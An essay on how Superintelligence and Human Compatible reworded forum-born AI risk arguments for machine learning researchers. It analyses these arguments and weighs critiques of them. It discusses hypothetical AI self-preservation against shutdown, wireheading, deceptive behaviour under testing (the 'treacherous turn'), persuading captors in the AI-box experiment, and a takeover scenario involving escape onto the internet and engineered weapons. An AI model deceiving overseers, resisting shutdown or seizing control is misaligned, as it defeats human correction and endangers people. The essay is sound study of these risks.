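# How Superintelligence and Human Compatible carried AI risk arguments to machine learning researchers

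## The two books and the forum arguments behind them

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that artificial intelligence more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Most of their reasoning is older than either book. Novelists and a few mathematicians had sketched parts of it by the 1970s. From the 1990s, a loose circle of writers on internet mailing lists and blogs, most of them outside universities, developed it much further. The books brought these arguments to readers who had never seen the forums, including researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

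### The authors and their books

Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford centre for research on large-scale risks to civilisation. Oxford University Press published his book *Superintelligence* in July 2014, for readers willing to follow a long and often speculative philosophical argument. Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than any person could take control of the future, and that its goals would not include human welfare unless someone had managed to make it one of them. He concludes that people need to work out how to control such a machine before anyone builds one.

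Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Viking published his *Human Compatible* for a general audience in 2019. In it, he argues that researchers design machines to pursue fixed objectives, and that a capable enough machine will cause disaster if its objective is badly chosen. He proposes instead that designers build machines that are unsure what people want and treat instructions and corrections as evidence about it.

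Eliezer Yudkowsky, the central figure among the forum writers, has never held a university post. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute itself published his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for a benevolent machine, in 2001.

### Mailing lists, blogs and LessWrong

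The Extropians mailing list opened in 1991 for people who hoped to use technology to escape human limits such as ageing. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, credited the list's discussions with many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. He was well placed to know, but outsiders cannot check the earliest cases because subscribers had agreed to keep the first years of discussion private, and the archive others later copied goes back only to 1996.

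According to a participant's memoir, *My recollection of how this all got started*, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list that most people cannot think coherently about technology too far beyond what they already know. He started a separate list for the most startling ideas, called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". Its main topic was artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the list's first message to February 2000.

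Overcoming Bias, a group blog about human reasoning, began in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main contributors. In February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the seed material for LessWrong, a community site where readers vote and comment. Some of the site's first users came from SL4, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers around the site and Yudkowsky's essays.

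Academics took part from early on. Rice's timeline lists Bostrom among the contributors on one of the first snapshots of Overcoming Bias. Bostrom also co-edited the Oxford University Press volume that contains Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), and the two wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) for a Cambridge handbook. Before the Oxford volume appeared, Yudkowsky asked the mailing lists to look for gross mistakes in a draft of his chapter. Hibbard (2006) replied on SL4 and copied three other lists.

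### Four claims

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of a superintelligent machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. In the paper, "intelligence" means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

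The thesis depends largely on that definition. Under it, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever else it would need for moral facts to motivate it, and be no less powerful. This is Bostrom's answer to the objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that harming people is wrong. He allows minor exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers which machines are possible, not which ones people will build, though Bostrom thinks a goal like counting grains of sand would be easier to install than human values.

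Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives an example in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. Bostrom lists five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

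In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad points out a gap in this reasoning. Bostrom moves from a claim about goals, that certain things would help with most of them, to a claim about agents, that many of them will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad holds that this calls for a correspondingly strong argument. The chess robot example does not provide one because the robot has a single goal, so nothing else it values can weigh against staying switched on. Whether real systems will be like that is the point in dispute.

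A misspecified objective is a goal that leaves out something the machine's designers care about. Russell's usual illustration is King Midas and the golden touch. Omohundro (2009) gives a more technical example in *AGI-08 Talk*. If programmers tell a chess robot to maximise the number in the register that counts its wins, it can raise the number directly without ever playing. Omohundro's remedy was to define the goal by what should happen in the world, which removes that error but still leaves room for others. Yudkowsky (2006), the draft of the Oxford chapter, distinguishes technical failure, in which programmers misunderstand what their own code does, from philosophical failure, in which they build what they intended and it benefits nobody.

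An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises very fast: a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a better designer, which does the same again. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in an academic article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The philosopher David Chalmers later turned the idea into an argument with numbered premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for machines of at least human level, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. In outline:

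1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers qualifies each line with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, unwillingness or deliberate prevention. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

Chalmers distinguishes this from a related idea, the speed explosion. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the machines start doing that work. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. As Chalmers says, physical limits would stop the series, though perhaps only at speeds far beyond the human brain's.

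The four claims form one argument. A machine's goal could be almost anything, and people who try to write down the right goal may well omit something. A machine with the wrong goal then has reasons to resist correction. If its capability also rises quickly, people may have little time to fix the mistake.

### Publications from 1965 to 2019

Histories of these ideas start well before the internet. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) starts with the computing pioneer Alan Turing, while Muehlhauser goes back to an 1863 essay by the novelist Samuel Butler. Muehlhauser also found that I. J. Good explained in 1970 why an off-switch might not help, since the machine could recommend its own operators and make sure they were well paid. In a 1977 novel by Thomas J. Ryan, a program tries to preserve itself and gain resources, and fakes its own death to grow in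 secret.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) stated that last idea in academic form three decades later. The table lists the main publications and each author's position.

| Year | Work | Author's position | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* | Researcher, Trinity College, Oxford, and Atlas Computer Laboratory | *Advances in Computers* |
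| 1996 | Yudkowsky, *Staring into the Singularity* | None at a university | The web |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* | Singularity Institute | The institute's own publication |
| 2008 | Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* | Self-Aware Systems, Palo Alto | Proceedings of the First AGI Conference |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* | Singularity Institute | Edited volume, Oxford University Press |
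| 2010 | Chalmers, *The Singularity* | Australian National University | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* |
| 2012 | Bostrom, *The Superintelligent Will* | University of Oxford | *Minds and Machines* |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | University of Oxford | Oxford University Press |
| 2019 | Russell, *Human Compatible* | University of California, Berkeley | Viking |

Academic work on the arguments came before the amateur discussion. Good had the credentials and published in a respectable venue in 1965, but Chalmers reports that his article went largely unappreciated. Discussion then moved mostly to internet forums, popular books and workshops organised by the Singularity Institute. Chalmers suspected that the idea's speculative flavour put academics off.

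Chalmers's own article came partly out of that world, since an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to think further about the subject. The article drew 26 contributions to a symposium in the same journal, by his count (Chalmers, 2012, *The singularity*). This response is good evidence that scholars were now willing to discuss the topic in print, but it doesn't show that they agreed, and readers of a consciousness journal don't represent machine learning researchers well.

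### Register, messenger and what varies with them

Academic register is the style of scholarly writing, with defined terms, stated premises, hedged claims, citations and a recognised publisher. Forum-native writing is AI risk writing that first appeared on mailing lists, blogs and forums, mostly by people outside universities. It usually has coined vocabulary, playful analogies and comments from other users instead of referee reports, and its writers usually assume that readers know the earlier discussion.

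An exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan shows how the forum style of argument can fail with an outsider. Yudkowsky had challenged Caplan to say which of several statements he denied. The first put the orthogonality thesis in a single sentence that also asserted that "moral internalism is false" (moral internalism is the view that anyone who recognises a moral truth thereby has some motive to act on it). Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest too "jargony" to know whether he agreed. Bostrom's 2012 article spends several pages on the same thesis and thanks three anonymous referees. The contrast is only suggestive, because Caplan is one reader and the article had far more room.

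Some texts mix academic and forum styles. Muehlhauser's history was a LessWrong post, but it ends with a list of about thirty references. A university press published Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, but in the draft he warns against the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake", the mistake of assuming that a machine will do something because it can. He also explains in the draft that he could find no major works on the topic to cite.

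How readers receive an argument may depend on its register and on at least four other things: the visible credentials and affiliations of the person making it, the venue, the strength of the claim, and the date. Venue matters because a press or journal lends its reputation to what it prints and reaches its own readers. It overlaps with academic register, which involves a recognised publisher.

A scholarly rewrite often changes the strength of a claim as well as its tone, and the change in strength is easy to overlook. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers asked readers to accept only that human-level AI would arrive "within centuries", and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. A reader who dismissed the essay but took Chalmers's article seriously might have been responding only to the difference in forecasts. Yudkowsky's position also shifted.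 He later marked the essay obsolete, and in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) he insists that concern about superintelligence does not imply that it is coming soon. Academic credentials do not guarantee caution either, since Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, calls *Human Compatible* better proof than *Superintelligence* that top scientists take the danger seriously, because it is more recent and its author has more relevant expertise. Alexander also finds it more accessible and far less weird in tone. He thinks Russell defends a much weaker claim than the ones Bostrom concentrates on, one that doesn't involve a very fast takeoff or swarms of nanobots. By 2019, news coverage of deepfakes and biased algorithms had also made the public used to the idea that AI causes harm. Alexander was already persuaded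 of the risk, and the index of Russell's book has an entry for his blog, so the review is weak evidence of how sceptical researchers responded. It is more useful as a list of differences between the books. If researchers did receive Russell better than Bostrom, or Bostrom better than the forums, any of these differences could be the reason.

Omohundro's experience shows how hard it is to isolate one of them. He presented the chess argument at an AI conference in language so plain that, he says, his nine-year-old nephew can explain it to friends. He also recalls audience members at some of his older lectures standing up red in the face and shouting. If his recollection is right, plain wording and an expert speaker were not enough. But he also told the conference audience that a carelessly designed chess robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", and an audience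 may object to such a strong claim whoever makes it.

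## How the books reworded the forum arguments

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell all argue for some version of the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, and warn about misspecified objectives. They word these arguments very differently, and their claims sometimes differ in strength.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for the Oxford volume is a useful early version of the arguments because he wrote it for outsiders and Bostrom (2014) quotes it in *Superintelligence*. Russell draws on a chapter of *Human Compatible* to set out his own versions for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. The table gives a characteristic phrase from each author.

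| Argument | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Bostrom, 2014 | Russell, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any goal can go with any intelligence | The artists "did not think about the insectoid's mind" | Any intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal" | For engineers, the thesis is "just a given" |
| Most goals call for survival and resources | "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else" | "likely to be pursued by a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" | "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead" |
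| A badly stated goal is fulfilled to the letter | "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" | "Paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles" | "the standard model is the failure mode" |

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Yudkowsky begins with old science fiction magazine covers that show a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists assumed that the alien would find her attractive, as if attractiveness belonged to the woman and did not depend on who was looking. He thinks people make the same mistake when they expect an AI to share human motives. His premise is that human minds are a small cluster among all possible minds. He mostly uses it to warn against expecting human motives, and he does not claim that every pairing of goal and intelligence is possible.

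Bostrom reprints the passage and jokes that the publisher probably just wanted a cover that would sell. He then turns the warning into what he calls the orthogonality thesis, adding a definition of intelligence and some exceptions. For instance, a very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex goals. Readers can accept his thesis without rejecting moral internalism, which the version that Caplan found jargony required them to do.

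The thesis becomes threatening only when combined with Bostrom's claim that pointless goals are easier to build into a machine than humane ones. In his 2012 article, Bostrom called a pi-calculating superintelligence "probably technically easier" to build than one with humane values. In the book he strengthened this to "in fact technically a lot easier", and added that without special effort the first superintelligence may have some such goal. The book's main support for the claim is a comparison that the article lacks. A programmer can easily write code that counts how many digits of pi a machine has calculated, but nobody knows how to write code that measures human flourishing. This comparison works well for goals that programmers write by hand, but it does little to establish Bostrom's other claim, that simple goals are also easier for a machine to learn.

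Russell quotes Bostrom's thesis and defends it with examples from ordinary engineering. A self-driving car will accept any address as its destination, and improving its driving will not make it reject addresses divisible by 17. Reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, likewise accept any reward signal. Readers can check this against software they already build, without forming a view about aliens or the space of possible minds. However, these examples show only that people can give programs of this kind any objective, while Bostrom's thesis is about every possible agent.

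Russell is also less careful with the philosophy. He credits Bostrom's thesis to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom agrees that Hume's view would support his thesis but denies that he needs it, and lists three ways the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. One is that a machine might have a desire strong enough to override any motivation that came from its moral beliefs. A philosopher who rejects Hume could therefore accept Bostrom's argument and still object to Russell's.

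### Survival and resources

In Yudkowsky's one-sentence version, a machine may neither love people nor hate them, but it can still use their atoms for something else. He assumes that the machine is indifferent to people and has some use for matter, and concludes that indifference is enough to kill them. The sentence is memorable, but it leaves open how many kinds of machine would want the atoms and how many could take them.

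Bostrom keeps the image in a drier form, mentioning that human bodies contain "conveniently located atoms". He takes the general argument from Omohundro, whose two papers on it he calls pioneering, but he drops Omohundro's word "drives". A drive sounds like an urge that a person feels and may resist. Bostrom points out that people file tax returns because not filing would interfere with other things they want, and that nobody would call this a drive.

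Omohundro argued that a chess robot would have a reason to stay switched on. Bostrom extends this to many agents whose goals concern the future, even ones that place no value on their own survival. He argues similarly for the other means on his list, then qualifies nearly all of them. An agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. It might prefer less intelligence if thinking uses too many resources. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain. An agent may also find that gathering more resources isn't worth the effort if it faces equally powerful rivals or lacks the technology to do it easily.

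With these qualifications, instrumental convergence is a fairly modest claim about most agents. It becomes alarming in the case of a superintelligence that has no serious opponents and can acquire resources more and more easily. Bostrom thinks such a machine would send self-copying probes across the reachable universe even if its goals concerned only its home planet, because extra resources could always add a little more protection. His argument about human extinction therefore depends heavily on whether one machine could reach that position.

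Russell drops Bostrom's qualifications, "likely" and "a broad spectrum", and writes that self-preservation, resource acquisition and, in the extreme case, taking over the world will arise "as subgoals of any objective we do build in". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a machine whose objective was to be switched off as soon as possible would have no reason to prevent it. Russell's own remedy also depends on exceptions, since he wants to build machines that have an objective and still let people switch them off. His claim makes more sense if it applies only to machines that are certain of a fixed objective, which is the kind he is arguing against.

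Russell is just as firm that people could not switch off a superintelligent machine, because it would already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. He compares trying to do so with trying to beat the Go program AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. The comparison shows why knowing in principle how to win doesn't help against a stronger player. But AlphaGo and its opponent start each game with equal resources, and a machine in a data centre and the people who control its power supply may not. Neither Russell's comparison nor Bostrom's list shows that a machine with some reason to seek power would seek enough to disempower humanity, which is the gap Thorstad identified.

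### Goals fulfilled to the letter

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to train machines to value human happiness, using smiling faces as examples. He asks whether a superintelligence trained this way would cover the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. He argues that training can only rule out mistakes that come up during training. A weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to have learned the right goal, but a powerful one can produce them in other ways. In a note, Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with stressing that a safety measure can work in one context and fail catastrophically when the context changes.

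Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for the general failure in which a machine satisfies a stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who stated it. He illustrates it with a series of attempts to repair the goal. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into smiles. If it must do so without touching the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centres, or copies their minds into a computer and replays one minute of bliss forever. A machine that must avoid a guilty conscience removes the module that produces guilt.

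His last example comes from machine learning. A reinforcement learning system tries to maximise its total future reward, usually giving less weight to later reward. If people deliver the reward when the system behaves well, a weak system has to behave well to get it, but a sufficiently strong one can seize the reward mechanism and set the signal to its maximum. Bostrom calls this "wireheading", a science fiction writer's term that derives from experiments on electrical stimulation of the brain.

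Both books give much the same answer to the objection that a superintelligent machine would understand what its makers had meant. Bostrom agrees that it might, but says its goal would still be to do what the code specifies. It would use its understanding only to serve that goal, for instance by keeping its makers satisfied until they could no longer stop it. Russell is replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell answers that the machine may understand them perfectly well, but if its objective leaves them out, they do not count as problems for the machine.

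Bostrom uses paperclips for a related failure, "infrastructure profusion", in which the harm comes from what the machine builds in pursuit of its goal. Readers could easily dismiss the goal of making as many paperclips as possible as silly, so he works through more sensible goals. Suppose the goal is to make exactly one million paperclips, with success worth 1 and failure 0, and the machine estimates a small probability δ that it has miscounted. Counting again would reduce this probability to some smaller number δ′, so the expected gain from another count is δ − δ′, which is always above zero. A machine whose goal includes no penalty for counting will keep counting and keep building computers to check its counts. A target range, such as 999,000 to 1,001,000, leads to the same result.

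This argument holds only if there is no penalty for using more resources. If the designers subtract an amount *c* for each further use of resources, the machine stops once δ − δ′ falls below *c*. Bostrom states this condition in a footnote to the 2012 article, and in the book he allows that a goal might penalise large effects on the world. The difficulty is then to define "large effects" so that the machine cannot get round the definition.

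Bostrom shows that several plausible goals have disastrous readings, but he does not prove that every goal does. He tells readers to stay worried even when they can't find a disastrous reading of a goal, because a superintelligence might find one. That is reasonable advice for someone about to switch on such a machine. It also means that even a long, unsuccessful search is little evidence that a goal is safe, so a sceptic may feel that there is no way to answer Bostrom.

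Russell starts with the blunter claim that people cannot specify the objective completely and correctly, or foresee what a machine with superhuman abilities will do on a global scale with an incorrect one. He mentions paperclips and digits of pi in passing, but his main example is software that hundreds of millions of people had already used.

### Takeoff speeds and decisive strategic advantage

All three arguments can be true of a machine too weak to do much damage. Bostrom spends several chapters on how a machine might become strong enough, and most of his new vocabulary comes from those chapters. He begins by replacing "singularity", which he writes has picked up too many meanings and a "techno-utopian" air, with "intelligence explosion".

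Bostrom then lists five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, copying a human brain in software, biological enhancement, connecting brains to computers, and better networks and organisations. A superintelligence may be faster than a human mind, may consist of many minds working together, or may think better than humans do. He defines the "takeoff" as the period between when a machine reaches human level and when it becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

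Bostrom's model of the takeoff is a single equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is "optimisation power" (the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system), and *R* is "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). If recalcitrance is a constant *k* and the system does all the work of improving itself, so that O = I, then dI/dt = I/k and intelligence grows exponentially.

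In his second example the system gets easier to improve as it improves, with R = 1/I. At first outsiders supply a constant effort *c*, so dI/dt = cI, and Bostrom chooses *c* so that intelligence doubles every 18 months. At the "crossover" the system contributes as much effort as the outsiders do, so I = c. After that,

dI/dt = (c + I) I.

Solving from the crossover gives I/(c + I) = ½e^(ct). The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. At 18 months the right-hand side reaches 1, which requires *I* to be infinite. Bostrom says physical limits would intervene before then. By his definitions, even this runaway process is a moderate takeoff, not a fast one.

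The equation makes the assumptions easy to see, but it can't show that they are true. Bostrom admits that nobody knows how recalcitrance behaves near human level, but he concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one. Brundage's largely admiring review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, reports two objections. Hanson thinks that intelligence is a collection of many separate mental skills with no single place to improve it, and that one project therefore could not pull far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. Spending is only a rough measure of effort, but her finding counts against the link between *O* and growth that the model depends on. Hanson made his objection on Overcoming Bias and Grace made hers on LessWrong, so part of the debate over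 the university press book took place on the old sites.

Takeoff speed matters because it affects whether one project can gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Bostrom compares six technologies from the Cold War, including the fission bomb and satellite launches, and finds that the second country trailed the first by about one month to 60 months. A fast takeoff would be over before a rival that far behind had begun its own.

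A moderate takeoff could have the same result. Suppose two projects each need nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one starts six months ahead. The leader finishes in month 12, when the other is still three months short of the crossover. The leader could then disable its rival. The outcome would be a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could in principle be a democracy, but Bostrom is mostly concerned with the case where it is the machine.

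In the takeover scenario in Bostrom's Superintelligence, an AI improves itself, hides its plans, escapes onto the internet and then strikes. Tiny factories it has spread across the planet might release nerve gas or "mosquito-like robots" from every square metre at once. A separate box describes Yudkowsky's scenario from 2008, in which the AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that synthesises them and posts the results, and persuades someone to mix the vials into a primitive machine that builds better ones. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on such details, since a superintelligence would probably find a better plan. Elsewhere in the book, he estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives, and he pictures the happiness of each life as a teardrop of joy.

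Bostrom wrote in a more scholarly style than the forums, but he did not tone down the content or remove the jargon. He replaced much of the forums' vocabulary with terms such as "recalcitrance", "mind crime" (the mistreatment of conscious simulations inside a computer) and "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". An outsider like Caplan might find these no easier than Yudkowsky's terms, though Bostrom defines them and the index shows where. Brundage judged the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than anything before it. His list of earlier work consists of conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books, and leaves out the forums.

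### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's "treacherous turn" bears most directly on how machine learning researchers work. In this scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then stops without warning once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom introduces the idea to explain why nobody can establish that a superintelligence is safe by watching it in a closed test environment. Even an unfriendly machine will behave well there, since that is how it gets out. If friendly and unfriendly machines would pass with nearly the same probability, the tester learns almost nothing from a pass about which kind of machine it is.

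He imagines how competent people could miss this. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, and investigators blame poor judgement by the software. Engineers make the software smarter, and accidents fall. Over the years everyone learns that smarter systems are safer, and the data support this. Critics who predicted disaster have repeatedly been wrong. Then a team tests a much more general system, finds that its behaviour also improves as it gets smarter, and releases it.

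Deception of this kind requires a machine that has long-range goals, knows it is being tested and can conceal its plans. Bostrom also describes versions with fewer requirements. A machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy may serve him honestly for years, because good work is its only way to please him, until it can put electrodes in his brain. In another version, a machine deliberately malfunctions in a way that reassures the engineers, so that they will trust its successor.

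Tests still have some use. Bostrom notes that bad behaviour in a test is a clear sign of trouble, and that a machine is briefly vulnerable when it first realises it should hide something but has not yet hidden that thought. He suggests monitoring the machine continuously to catch that moment. But he asks researchers to accept that their usual evidence, a long record of good performance, could mislead them in the case that matters most. Good performance by present systems can neither refute nor support this claim.

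### What Bostrom took from the forums and from AI research

In the acknowledgements of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the membrane around the writing process as "fairly permeable". He thanks several dozen people for discussions, including Yudkowsky, Hanson, and prominent AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. He also thanks Muehlhauser, who was running Yudkowsky's institute, for especially detailed comments.

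The bibliography of *Superintelligence* lists nine works by Yudkowsky: two from academic publishers, five from his own institute, a web page, and a LessWrong post. Bostrom's largest single borrowing from him is probably "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for a machine that does what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Bostrom explains and defends it over several pages. The endnotes lead quickly to the forum literature, but a reader who skipped them could easily take many of the ideas to be Oxford philosophy.

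Some of the borrowed evidence is weak. To show that people might let a confined AI out, Bostrom cites what he calls an informal experiment, which Yudkowsky described on the web in 2002. One person played the AI and had two hours of typed conversation to persuade another to release it. The "AI" succeeded in three of five games. This shows at most that some people can be persuaded. Bostrom adds, reasonably, that a superintelligence could do whatever a human can, but five games are too few to estimate how often such persuasion would work.

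The forum writers accepted the reworded arguments as a statement of their own position. *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, a reference page Yudkowsky wrote with others, calls the book the original book-length introduction to the basics of AI alignment theory, the study of how to make machines pursue the goals people intend.

AI researchers could have come across the arguments before 2014 in the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook. Bostrom found his example of a machine that turns the solar system into a computer to settle the Riemann hypothesis there, credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The same chapter cites Omohundro for the suggestion that even an innocuous chess program could endanger society, and Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on designing machines to be friendly from the start. The passage comes after more than a thousand pages on other subjects, so many students may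 never have reached it, but Russell took the forum writers seriously enough to cite them years before he wrote *Human Compatible*.

### Russell's standard model and three principles

Russell's book centres on criticising his own field's reliance on fixed objectives, which he calls the standard model of AI. According to the review by AI and Faith, he thinks this works only if the objective is sure to be complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machine. Neither condition will hold as machines become more capable. The fault therefore lies in the design, and choosing objectives more carefully won't remove it.

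Russell's present-day example is the recommender system, the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its designers tell it to maximise the rate at which users click on what it shows them. Russell writes that such systems have learned to do this by manipulating people's preferences, with disastrous results for democracy. If he is right, a misspecified objective has already done serious harm without superintelligence. The example bears only on the claim about bad objectives, because a recommender system can cause the damage he describes without resisting being switched off.

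The evidence for that damage was also disputed. Slate Star Codex cites a study that found no increase in support for right-wing populism from social media use, and others that found YouTube's algorithm did not tend to radicalise viewers. Some critics replied that an earlier algorithm had been worse. Alexander is uneasy about using examples like this to support a case for future danger, because if they turn out to be exaggerated, people may remember that AI scientists had been wrong before.

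Russell's remedy is to make machines uncertain about their objective. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) lists his three principles, which amount to the following:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them comes ultimately from human behaviour.

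In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a later restatement, Russell argues that a machine must pursue human objectives, and that it must be uncertain about them unless people can specify them completely and correctly. This approach does not require people to put their values into words.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the idea with Robbie, a household robot that shops and books appointments for a woman named Harriet. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, gives a similar example in an article on Russell's work, in which a robot watches someone's morning routine, infers that coffee matters to her, and makes it without being asked.

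Alexander uses paperclips to show how the principles change a machine's behaviour. Told to make paperclips, the machine judges that its owner most likely wants it to bend the metal rod on the table, but assigns a small probability to her wanting the whole world converted. A wrong guess would take it further from its real aim, so it asks her. If it starts turning her dog into paperclips and she lunges for the off switch, it treats this as evidence that it has misunderstood her and lets her switch it off. It also has no reason to wirehead by forcing her to keep saying "thank you", because her thanks are information about whether it has done well, and forced thanks would add none.

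One difficulty is where the machine's initial guesses come from. Slate Star Codex repeats Russell's example of a robot with excellent evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, when she actually values them at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered this possibility, it will never discover it, however much evidence it gets, but if it considers every possibility, it can learn almost nothing, because each observation might apply only to that minute and that room. Russell concedes that no working system solves this.

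Bostrom had discussed related ideas under the headings of value learning and indirect normativity. In one note, he describes a machine that always acts on its best guess about a standard its designers have defined only indirectly, and that investigates the standard in order to meet it. This is close to Russell's second principle. Russell contributed by making the idea central to his case, expressing it in the mathematics of his field, and presenting it as a research programme already under way.

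### Whether Russell sounds more normal and claims less

Alexander observed that *Human Compatible* makes the risk sound normal and that it defends a weaker claim than Bostrom's. Each of these would help explain a better reception.

Russell's examples are more ordinary than Bostrom's. Russell uses an errand-running robot and a car that won't refuse to drive to an address, while Bostrom uses robot mosquitoes. Slate Star Codex reports that "singleton" does not appear in Russell's index and that the book covers the weird material only briefly. Russell does quote the roboticist Hans Moravec on "unhuman superminds" filling cyberspace, introduce the intelligence explosion, and borrow Bostrom's phrase "cosmic endowment" for the resources of the universe that humanity might one day use.

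In the magazine article, Russell writes that some well-known AI researchers use arguments that "hardly merit refutation", and he attributes the field's reluctance to discuss the risk to denial and tribalism. Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* by saying that many of its points are probably wrong, and apologises for how often he has had to write "possibly" and "might". He also defines more terms and states more exceptions. *Superintelligence* is the more academic of the two books by the usual standards of academic style. If *Human Compatible* sounds more normal, that is more likely because of its everyday examples and Russell's standing in the field.

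Alexander's second observation holds for the route to catastrophe. Bostrom's main scenario needs a machine that improves quickly, outruns every competitor and gains control of the world. Russell needs only machines that exceed human abilities, pursue objectives with something missing, and are hard to correct. Because his argument makes fewer assumptions, a researcher who thinks fast takeoff is absurd can still accept it. But it depends heavily on the assumption that the machines are hard to correct. Bostrom explains at length how a machine could become too powerful to stop, while Russell mostly relies on the claim that a superintelligent machine would anticipate attempts to stop it. He therefore gives less support to a reader who doubts that the machine could win.

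On other points Russell claims as much as Bostrom, or more. Both say the outcome could be catastrophic for humanity, but Russell's statement about subgoals has none of Bostrom's exceptions. Russell also asks more of AI researchers. Bostrom wants more people to work on the control problem, which researchers in other areas can support without changing their own work, whereas Russell tells them that the standard model is "simply bad engineering" and that they must rebuild the foundations of AI.

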